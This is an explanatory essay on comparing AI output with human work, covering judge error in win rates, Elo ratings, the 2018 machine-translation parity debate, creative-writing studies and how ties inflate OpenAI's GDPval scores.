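So far we have treated the judge's verdict as correct. In practice, evaluators often want to know which response careful human judges would prefer, but they use a cheaper judge that is sometimes wrong.

Random errors in the verdicts move a model's win rate towards 50%, but a true rate of 50% stays the same because the errors take away as many wins as they add. Suppose the true win rate is 70%, and 20% of the verdicts are reversed at random. Out of 100 comparisons, the model keeps 80% of its 70 wins and is credited with 20% of its 30 losses, so its observed win rate is 56 + 6 = 62%. With the same error rate, a true win rate of 30% becomes 38%.

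Errors that favour one side do move it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, give a formula that covers both cases. Let *p* be the true win rate, *a* the chance that the judge is right when the model's response is better, and *b* the chance that the judge is right when the reference response is better. Then

observed win rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

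When *p* is 50%, this equals 50% + (*a* − *b*)/2, so the line stays at 50% only if *a* = *b*, meaning the judge is equally accurate in both directions.

Gao and colleagues measured these accuracies for two models that are now old, treating human judgments as correct. The table shows the formula's results for their figures from the simplest prompt, which asked only for scores, and for three invented judges.

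| Judge | *a* | *b* | Observed at a true 30% | At a true 50% | At a true 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% of verdicts reversed | 80% | 80% | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 65% | 45% | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 78% | 53% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro is the most worrying judge in the table. With it as the judge, a true win rate of 70% would be measured as 69%, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out at that rate. A system that loses 70% of its comparisons would be measured at 57% and appear to be ahead.

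Such a bias can arise if a judge favors a feature, such as greater length, that is more common in one side's responses. More generally, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an uncorrected win rate estimates how often the judge prefers a response, which may differ from how often people do.

If the evaluator knows *a* and *b*, the formula can be turned around:

*p* = (observed win rate + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

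With 20% of verdicts reversed, an observed 62% gives the correct (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 70%. *a* and *b* must be estimated from a sample of human judgments, and when the judge is poor, the correction magnifies any error in them. For a judge that picks at random, the denominator is zero and the true rate can't be recovered.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, even with a much stronger judge. GPT-5.2 judged responses from Qwen3-235B with accuracies of 64% and 50% in the two directions. The denominator is therefore 0.14, so a one-point error in the observed win rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate. Leaving the win rate uncorrected was no better, since the intervals for Qwen3-235B never contained the true rate. Three other methods, which also combine the judge's verdicts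 with a sample of human ones, gave intervals of moderate width that did contain it.

### From win rates to Elo ratings

With many models to compare, researchers often turn win rates into a single rating for each model. The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that each competitor has a fixed strength and that only the difference in strength determines the chance of winning. *Elo ratings*, best known from chess, express this on a familiar scale. If A has rating *R*A and B has rating *R*B, the chance that A wins is

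1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the exponent in the formula is zero, which makes the expected win rate 50%. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%. If a judge reversed a fifth of the verdicts at random, a 70% win rate would fall to 62%, and the corresponding lead would shrink from 147 points to 85.

Ratings have no fixed zero. Adding 1,000 points to every competitor's rating changes none of the predictions, so a model's rating can't show by itself whether the model writes better than people. In Chatbot Arena, models compete only with other models, so there is no human baseline. If the organisers entered a group of human writers as a competitor, that group's rating would be the baseline.

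Elo systems usually update ratings after each contest:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and *K* sets how quickly ratings change. If *K* is 20 and a model with an expected result of 0.7 draws, it loses 4 points and its opponent gains 4, because the draw is evidence that the two are closer in quality than their ratings implied.

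Tang and colleagues tested that assumption by leaving the ratings unchanged after draws. The ratings then predicted later contests about 1% to 3% better in relative terms, even though the predictions still had to include draws. On a dataset of search questions, for example, the accuracy of Bradley–Terry ratings rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gain is small, but it fits their finding that draws have more to do with easy questions than with equally good models.

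### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single rating per competitor only works if the win rates are consistent. If A and B have a 50% win rate against each other, and A beats C 68% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that B will also beat C 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues found an exception when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o had a 50% win rate against each other, but GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time.

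A difference of four points is small, but such differences together make rankings unstable. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, using each model as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank whichever opponent was used. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of the rankings.

Preferences can even go round in a circle without anyone being inconsistent. Three judges rank texts A, B and C as follows:

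- judge 1: A, B, C
- judge 2: B, C, A
- judge 3: C, A, B

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this paradox to the medieval thinker Ramon Llull and the Marquis de Condorcet, and suggests that a language model's own circular preferences may come from a similar mixture of consistent rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that circular preferences can also appear when judges compare different pairs on different qualities.

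In this example, A's win rate is 67% against B and 33% against C, for an average of 50%, the parity line. B and C also average 50%, but no two of the texts are evenly matched. If A is a model's text and B and C are by two people, the model is "at human level" on average while beating one person and losing to the other.

Full circles seem to be rare once researchers average over many tasks. Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 models when the judge saw every pair in both orders, though GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of individual instructions in the four trios they examined. Win rates from human votes in Chatbot Arena don't meet stricter rules for consistency, but *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 still beat every other model in its selection. Inferring human parity indirectly is a bigger risk. If one model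 is level with people and a second is level with the first, it is reasonable to guess that the second is close to people too, but only a direct comparison can show it.

### Averaging ratings instead of counting wins

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is to have people rate each text, often from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) argues that these averages can misrepresent what people prefer.

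One reason to use pairwise comparisons is that annotators use scales differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because a win counts the same no matter which annotator chose it.

A five-point scale also hides differences within each point. Suppose an annotator values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and always rounds up when scoring. A journalist's stories are all worth 3.0 and get a 3. Half of a model's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4.

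| Measure | Journalist | Model | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 3.0 | 2.6 | journalist |
| Average rating | 3.0 | 3.5 | model |
| Win rate | 50% | 50% | neither |

The ratings reverse the order of the true averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this can happen when the two sources are close in quality. The win rate is also wrong if the average value is what matters, because it gives a narrow win the same weight as a heavy loss.

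They also criticize pairwise comparison because a system that wins more than half of the time may still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. If a model's summaries are slightly better than a journalist's on six articles out of ten but invent a quotation in each of the other four, its win rate is 60%, but a newspaper would be unlikely to use it. People also differ in how they weigh such failures, so one person might judge by the number of wins and another by the worst text from each source.

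Their solution leaves that weighing to the annotators. Each person reads several texts from both sources and then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one source is the better writer. The evaluator averages these estimates and tests whether the result differs from 50%.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by a person and by four versions of GPT-3 without being told which of the five sources was human. When asked the direct question, the crowdworkers placed each larger version of GPT-3 significantly ahead of the next smaller one, as expected. Average ratings were significantly higher for the larger version in only one of the three pairs.

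The two methods also gave different results for the human writer. The human stories' average rating was 0.39 points lower than that of the largest version's stories, a difference significant at the 10% level. When asked directly, the same crowdworkers put the chance that the human was the better writer at 54% on average, which wasn't significantly different from 50%.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky trust the second result more, partly because earlier research had found that people couldn't tell this version's writing from a human's. But people can prefer one story even if they can't tell which one a human wrote. The direct question did better on the GPT-3 versions, and this is stronger evidence for their method because the expected order there didn't depend on treating the two questions as the same.

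## Model text judged against human-written references

A win rate near 50% is informative only if the judges can tell good text from bad and the human-written references are good. Researchers argued over both conditions in 2018, after Microsoft announced that its translation system was as good as professional translators.

### Microsoft's parity claim

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues tested a machine translation system. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The human baseline was an average rating rather than the 50% line. Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations.

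Each translation in the table received at least 1,827 ratings. Translations in the same group did not differ significantly after an adjustment for how generously each worker rated.

| Translation | Average rating | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best new system | 69.0 | 1 |
| New professional translation | 68.5 | 1 |
| Google Translate output with human corrections | 67.3 | 2 |
| Best system in a 2017 competition | 62.3 | 3 |
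| Human translation that came with the test set | 62.1 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public service | 56.0 | 4 |
| Google's public service | 54.1 | 4 |

The Microsoft team knew that the test set's human translation contained errors, and they ordered a new translation and claimed only a tie with it. If they had kept the original translation as the only reference, they could have reported a lead of about 7 points over people.

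This study had many ratings, so it was less likely than a small one to miss a real difference, and the averages were only half a point apart. The bigger problem was that the crowdworkers judged each sentence on its own.

### Whole documents and professional judges

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same machine and professional translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. This time the judges compared the two translations directly and could call a tie. One group chose the translation that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese text (*adequacy*). The other group chose the better English text without seeing the Chinese (*fluency*). Both groups judged single sentences in random order as well as whole articles.

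| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | sentence | 103 | 19 | 86 | 54.1% |
| Adequacy | document | 74 | 22 | 104 | 42.5% |
| Fluency | sentence | 66 | 36 | 106 | 40.4% |
| Fluency | document | 44 | 57 | 99 | 36.3% |

The judges had no significant preference on the adequacy of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They significantly preferred the human translation in the other three rows.

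Raters who judge single sentences can miss inconsistencies across an article. In an article about a new app, the professional translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Any one of these names might pass in a single sentence, but together they would confuse a reader of the whole article. The system's main handicap was that it translated each sentence separately, and rating the sentences separately hid the effects.

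The sentence and document figures come from partly different judges, because Läubli and colleagues excluded some sentence ratings from people who had already seen those sentences in full articles. But the two translators whose ratings gave the machine a 54.1% win rate for adequacy on sentences also judged 100 documents between them. The machine had 36 wins, 15 ties and 49 losses on these documents, a win rate of 43.5%, so the drop doesn't come from a change of judges.

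The fluency results also show how ties can mislead. The machine won less often on documents than on sentences, but more ties raised its wins-or-ties rate from 49% to 50.5%. The 50.5% is below parity, because with that many ties, two equally good translations would each have a wins-or-ties rate of about 64%.

The judges' expertise may also matter, although the evidence is thinner. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had two professional translators and three language technology researchers rank translations of 299 sentences, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences visible. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly higher than the output of Microsoft's system. The researchers also ranked it higher, but by a smaller margin that wasn't significant. These groups are too small to tell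 us much about experts in general.

Another problem was that half of Microsoft's test consisted of Chinese text translated from English, which tends to be simpler than text originally written in Chinese. On these sentences, the machine was slightly but not significantly ahead of the human translation. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly ahead. The 2018 study of whole documents used only articles originally written in Chinese, which may explain some of the difference between its result and Microsoft's.

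### Two professionals who were not equal

For the 2020 study, Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second professional translation from another company, which had a native English speaker check the text. Translators compared the machine translation with the new human one, and the two human translations with each other. The table shows win rates on whole documents, with each tie counted as half a win.

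| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against translation A | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Machine against translation B | 45.5% | 28.5% |
| Translation B against translation A | 31.5% | 55.0% |

On adequacy, the gap between the machine translation and each professional translation was smaller than the gap between the two professional translations. The exact gaps are uncertain because different groups of judges made these comparisons. However, the preference for translation A over translation B was highly significant, while the preference for translation B over the machine translation was not.

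Translation B seems to have lost accuracy during the editing. One of the researchers checked 150 sentences from each translation without knowing which was which. Some of the meaning was missing from 62 sentences in translation B, compared with 34 in the machine's version and 22 in translation A. In one case, translation B left out that meetings between two companies were recent. Errors overall were more common in the machine's version, where 118 sentences had at least one, compared with 103 in translation B and 81 in translation A.

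Translations A and B are both professional translations of the same articles. A company that had ordered only B could have concluded that the machine was about as accurate as a professional, but with only A it would have concluded the opposite.

### Translation since then

These results are dated, as the system that Microsoft tested in 2018 is far behind current ones. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has since adopted several of the critics' recommendations. In 2019 it used only texts originally written in the source language and let judges see the surrounding document. Under these rules, judges rated the human translation from English to Czech significantly better than the output of a system that had beaten the human reference the year before.

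Systems have also caught up with human references under the stricter rules. Human references were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) and for 6 of 15 in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). In both years, professional annotators marked errors and scored the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system of 2025, won in 14 pairs.

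The drop from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 isn't a clean measure of progress because the language pairs changed. In 2025 the organisers also picked news, speech and social media texts that a program had predicted would be hard to translate, and these may have been harder for human translators too.

Some of the references were bad. In 2024, before the human evaluation began, an automatic check gave the Russian and Hindi references the lowest scores. The company that produced the Russian references improved them, but the one that produced the Hindi references said they were flawless. Annotators later put the Hindi references in the third group.

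Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the WMT evaluations in which annotators mark and grade every error. The human reference scored best in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year, the two German references came 6th and 9th of 19, the Spanish reference came 8th of 15, and the Chinese translation of Japanese texts came 2nd of 15.

These ranks make human translators look worse than the official results do. In the main WMT evaluation of 2024, both German references and the Spanish one were in the top group. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues ranked the translations by score alone, while a top group can contain many translations whose scores don't differ significantly. A human translation that ranks 8th by score can therefore also be tied for first. The two evaluations also marked errors differently,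 which may have contributed to the gap.

A reference's rank also depends on its competitors, so it can fall even if the reference gets no worse. Annotators marked at least one error in only 19% of the passages in the 2024 Spanish reference, which ranked 8th, but in 86% of those in a 2022 Chinese reference, which ranked 1st. The error rates aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators and guidelines changed and three annotators marked the Chinese reference.

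Weak references can also distort automatic scores, which compare a system's output with the reference. Kim and colleagues put wrong names into references, for example by crediting a little-known painter's work to Pablo Picasso. None of the metrics they tested reliably detected the errors, which changed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Judges can also mark a human-written reference as right or wrong, which gives the same text a second human baseline. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) does this for tasks such as continuing a dialogue, answering questions and summarising news. Three crowdworkers per response first voted on whether it was acceptable, and the majority decided. They judged the datasets' human-written responses as well as those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the share of human responses that passed is a measured human score.

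Separately, workers compared a human response with GPT-4's and chose the better one, or rated the two equally good or equally bad. The human baseline in this comparison is the 50% line, where workers prefer each side equally often.

People and GPT-4 both did well on correctness, but workers often preferred GPT-4's response when they saw the two together. A pairwise comparison can still separate two acceptable answers when nearly every answer passes and correctness scores are no longer useful for comparison.

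Workers who preferred GPT-4 often said that its responses were longer, more informative or more elegant. Those who preferred the human response liked its brevity. In one example, a man called Austin has a rough day at work, then goes to a bar and has a drink. The human reference answer to why he did this is "Settle down". The model's answer is a paragraph about relaxing, escaping the day's frustrations and seeking solace.

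The reference reply "Settle down" is correct, but anyone trying to write a good reply would say more. Several of the datasets are multiple-choice tests, so their references were written as short options for people to choose from. A model's win over such a reference is little evidence of whether people could write better replies if asked.

The workers' reasons are also hard to interpret because they ticked them on a list. On the form reproduced in the paper, workers choose the "more correct" answer, but the five reasons listed cover length, grammar, style and irrelevant information, not accuracy. We therefore can't tell how many workers chose GPT-4's response because it was more accurate.

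The paper's main argument concerns a different human score, which measures how often people pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models did worse than people at this task but better at producing responses. Both models are now several generations old, so this result also describes older models. Correctness scores and preferences still measure different things when newer models are tested.

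### Professional writers, with expert and lay readers

A stronger test would use professionals who wrote for the comparison. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US postgraduate programmes in creative writing. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

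GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. In a second condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had to imitate.

Two groups of readers compared the excerpts without knowing who wrote them. The experts were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay readers were 516 people with college degrees. Readers had to choose one excerpt, so there were no ties. They judged quality, and they also judged how well each excerpt captured the original author's style by comparing it with a passage by that author.

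The table shows the models' win rates. The paper gives estimates for the specially trained models, and the other rates are derived from its odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Models with instructions only | Models trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Lay readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| Lay readers | Style | 51% | 80% |

Before the special training, experts clearly preferred the professionals' writing, while lay readers had a slight but significant preference for the models' writing. After the training, both groups preferred the models' writing.

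The odds ratios make the preferences seem larger than these win rates do. For style after training, the experts' odds ratio was 8.16. This is the odds that a reader picks the model's excerpt divided by the odds that the reader picks the human's. With a win rate of 74%, these odds are 74/26 = 2.85 and 26/74 = 0.35, and their ratio is about 8.1, the square of the ordinary odds. When the paper describes "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing among experts, the human excerpts won a little less than three times as often as the models'.

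*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives higher percentages for what appears to be the same expert comparison. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the special training and AI writing in 62% after it. Three experts judged each pair, so these percentages may be higher because they count majority votes. If each expert independently picks the human text 73% of the time, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time, and a 58% preference for the model becomes 62%. A majority vote can therefore move a win rate further from 50%, much as it raised people's scores on tests with an answer key.

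Lay readers mostly gave flow and clarity as their reasons, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. The experts also disliked clichés, which were common in the models' writing before the special training. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from the first condition and 3% of those from the second.

Lay readers hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their kappa was 0.08 before the special training, compared with 0.41 for experts, where 0 is chance level. Some of this disagreement surely reflects taste, but some readers may have been guessing, and the study doesn't separate the two. A 57% win rate from such a group shows a small average preference for the models' writing, but it doesn't show that most readers found that writing clearly better.

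A larger but less controlled comparison had a similar result. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

The 2025 study has a good human reference by the standards of this field, but it tests an unusual skill, imitating another author. The specially trained models had an obvious advantage because they had been trained on everything that author had published. A novelist who loses at imitating Rushdie might still write a better story in her own voice. The comparison also covers only short excerpts, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say these models couldn't write coherent novels on their own.

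The 10,920 judgments also covered relatively few texts. Each specially trained model wrote a single excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones. The models beat 50% on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but each of those results depends on one AI excerpt. Adding readers would make the verdict on that excerpt more precise, but wouldn't show whether the model's next excerpt would be as good.

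The models with instructions only date from 2024, so the experts' preference for people is not evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### When readers see one story at a time

Pairwise comparisons can also miss how similar a model's outputs are to each other. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked 60 ordinary people and 60 models for stories of at most five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Judges rated the stories individually, so the human baseline was again an average rating.

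The 96 lay judges rated the models' stories as more creative than the people's, and so did three language models acting as judges. Longer and more complex language appeared to drive these ratings. The two expert judges, graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing, paid more attention to the ideas. Their ratings mostly agreed with automatic measures, on which people's stories were more novel, surprising and varied.

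"Expert" is a looser label here than in the study with professional writers, and there were only two judges. But the repetition in the models' stories is easy to verify. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. A judge comparing one such story with one human story may find the phrase good and has no reason to mark it down.

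## GDPval: model work against professionals' work

The studies of translators and fiction writers each tested one skill. OpenAI's GDPval applies the same kind of comparison to office work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks.

### Where the tasks come from

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they considered occupations in which at least 60% of tasks were digital and chose those with the highest total pay. People in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

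OpenAI then recruited experienced professionals to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished document, spreadsheet, video or other product. The deliverable is either an existing piece of work or something similar that the task's writer made for the benchmark. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must use a list of steps and screenshots to write a manual for booking the club's accommodation.

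GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task went through at least three reviews, and the writers revised it between reviews. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and the longest take weeks. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the original paper's scores come from these.

### From nine verdicts to a score

For each of the 220 tasks, the comparison works like this:

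1. The task writer's deliverable is the reference response.
2. The model does the task three times, with the same request and files.
3. Three other professionals from the occupation compare each of the model's deliverables with the reference, without being told which is which.
4. Each of these graders rates the model's deliverable as better than the professional's, as good or worse, and explains why.

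That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Graders took over an hour per comparison on average.

The score is less precise than it would be with 1,980 independent comparisons, because all nine verdicts on a task involve the same human deliverable. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 2 points. If the nine verdicts on each task were always identical, the margin would be 6.6 points, as with only 220 comparisons. The real margin is somewhere in between. Scores for a single occupation are much less precise, since each depends on five human deliverables.

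### Scores from September 2025 to April 2026

The first round evaluated seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest wins-or-ties rate, at 47.6%. The launch post, OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), describes this as "just under half the tasks". The paper says "just over half", apparently by mistake.

The top rate on the ICLR 2026 poster, roughly 74%, matches GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The highest rate in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is 84.9%.

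None of these figures shows directly whether the model won more often than it lost, because each adds ties to wins. But they do give the share of losses, which is enough to work out how many ties it would take to erase a lead. If *W* is the wins-or-ties rate and *t* the share of ties, the model wins *W* − *t* of the comparisons and loses 1 − *W*. It is ahead when

*t* < 2*W* − 1.

| Published | Model | Wins or ties | Losses | Ahead if ties are below |
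|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | cannot be ahead |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 60.6% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 69.8% |

Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half of its comparisons, so it was behind the professionals regardless of how many of the rest were ties. GPT-5.5 would be level with them only if about 70% of its comparisons were ties.

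### How much of each score is ties

Ties were far less common than that in all the results OpenAI has broken down. The GPT-5.2 announcement gives the share of "clear wins" for three models, and the other rows here, except the last, follow from those shares.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
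| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins-or-ties rate of two equals with this many ties | 51.7% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| Win rate, with a tie as half a win | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" figure | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

Both versions of GPT-5.2 were therefore ahead of the professionals, by 10 and 17 points on the win rate. Comparing the wins-or-ties rates with 50% gives larger leads of 21 and 24 points.

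OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with "top industry professionals". The professionals won or tied 50.2% of the same comparisons, because ties count for both sides. The model won 49.8% of the comparisons and lost 29.1%, which is better evidence that it was ahead.

Counting ties with wins also exaggerates the progress between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the wins-or-ties rate rose by 32 points, 18 of them from additional ties. The win rate rose by 23 points. The two deliverables may have become harder to tell apart in quality, or the graders may have become more willing to call a tie.

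The "no ties" figures presumably come from requiring graders to choose a winner. They are within 0.7 points of the win rates that count a tie as half a win, as we would expect if graders who can't decide choose roughly at random.

OpenAI gave only the wins-or-ties rate for GPT-5.5. If 21.1% of its comparisons were ties, as for GPT-5.2 Thinking, its win rate was about 74%, still a large lead over the professionals. But the models are hard to rank against each other without separate figures for wins and ties. GPT-5.5 Pro has a lower wins-or-ties rate than GPT-5.5, at 82.3%, but if it tied as rarely as GPT-5.2 Pro, its win rate would be about 75%, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

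The original paper also has a table of "win rates" in an appendix about saving time and money. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate there as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better than the human one, which would exclude ties. But the table's figures almost certainly include ties, because GPT-5's 39.0% is much closer to the 38.8% reported in the later announcement for wins or ties than to the 35.5% reported there for clear wins.

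The appendix calculates how long a job takes if an expert first tries GPT-5, checks the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough. Counting ties as well as wins makes sense here, because an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as a colleague's. On these assumptions, the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without the model, or 1.08 times as fast if only clear wins count.

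OpenAI's later launch tables don't continue the series. The table in *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) has scores on GDPval-AA, a related benchmark that compares models with each other. The table in *GPT-6 Astra* has no GDPval score at all.

### The professionals behind the 50% line

OpenAI looked for professionals with long experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Justice.

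A model with a 50% win rate is therefore level with a selected group of experts. Such a model would probably beat an average worker in the same occupation on these tasks, though nobody has tested average workers on them. The difference between the experts and average workers might be large in some occupations. For example, someone who became an order clerk last year would presumably write a different manual from a former clerk who has been promoted several times.

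The person who wrote each task also produced its reference. They knew what the request was for and which details mattered, often because they had done the task in their own job. Another expert with the same experience would have to work from the request and the files, as the model does.

OpenAI could have measured this advantage by having a second professional do each task and giving that work to the graders along with the models' work, but the study had no such control. If second professionals won only 40% of their comparisons with the task writers, a model that won 45% would be behind the writers but ahead of a typical colleague. Second professionals might also win close to 50%, and then the usual reading of the scores would be right. But two professionals' work can differ a lot, as the two companies' translations of the same Chinese articles did.

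This uncertainty matters most for scores a little below 50%, such as those of the best models in September 2025. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 beat the task writers, so they would presumably have beaten second professionals too, unless the second professionals were better than the writers.

### When graders disagree

To measure how consistent the graders were, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. The agreement between two graders is

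1 − |first value − second value|.

GDPval scores the agreement between two graders as 100% if they chose the same side, 50% if one chose a side and the other called a tie, and 0% if they chose opposite sides. Average agreement was 70.8%.

That agreement rate isn't very high, because two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was lower for the models whose work came closest to the professionals' than for the weaker models, whose work is easier to reject.

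If each comparison has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes, 71% agreement means each grader is right about 82% of the time. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, so GPT-5.2 Pro's 67% would correspond to a true win rate of about 76%, and GPT-5's 37% to about 30%. But some of the disagreement is surely about taste. One lawyer may want a short memo and another a thorough one, in which case the comparison has no right answer.

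Patwardhan and colleagues also took a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad the model's deliverables were.

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Usable, but the professional's is better | about 48% |
| Bad or catastrophic | about 29% |
| The model's is better after all | about 23% |

Ordinary disagreement between graders is enough to explain the 23% in the last row, as Patwardhan and colleagues also suggest. Ignoring ties, two graders disagree in about 29% of comparisons. In half of those, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader prefers the professional and the second prefers the model. GPT-5 lost about 63% of its comparisons, and 14.5 is 23% of 63. Because the experts looked again only at the losses, the 23% doesn't show that GPT-5's score was too low.

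By the same arithmetic, a second look would have reversed an even larger share of GPT-5's wins, about 39%, because there were fewer of them. Overall, the second opinions would have left the score unchanged.

About 3% of the sampled losses were rated catastrophic, for example because the model's deliverable insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. In a win rate, these count the same as any other loss. The professionals' deliverables weren't rated this way, so we don't know how often professionals fail as badly.

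OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this is only 5 points below the agreement between people. However, coin flips would give 50% agreement, and the automated grader exceeds that by 16 points, while people exceed it by 21. The automated grader agreed least with people on the work of OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because models tend to favour answers like their own. OpenAI recommends human graders and treats the automated one as a cheaper approximation.

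### Recognisable style and better formatting

The symmetry argument for the 50% line holds only if the judge doesn't know who made each deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but left the deliverables unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so some graders may well have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

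It isn't clear which way recognizing the model's work would move the scores. A grader who distrusts AI might look harder for mistakes, while one who is impressed that a program can make a slide deck might be generous. Asking graders to guess the source after each comparison would have helped test for an effect. If the model's win rate was the same whether graders guessed right or wrong, recognition probably made little difference.

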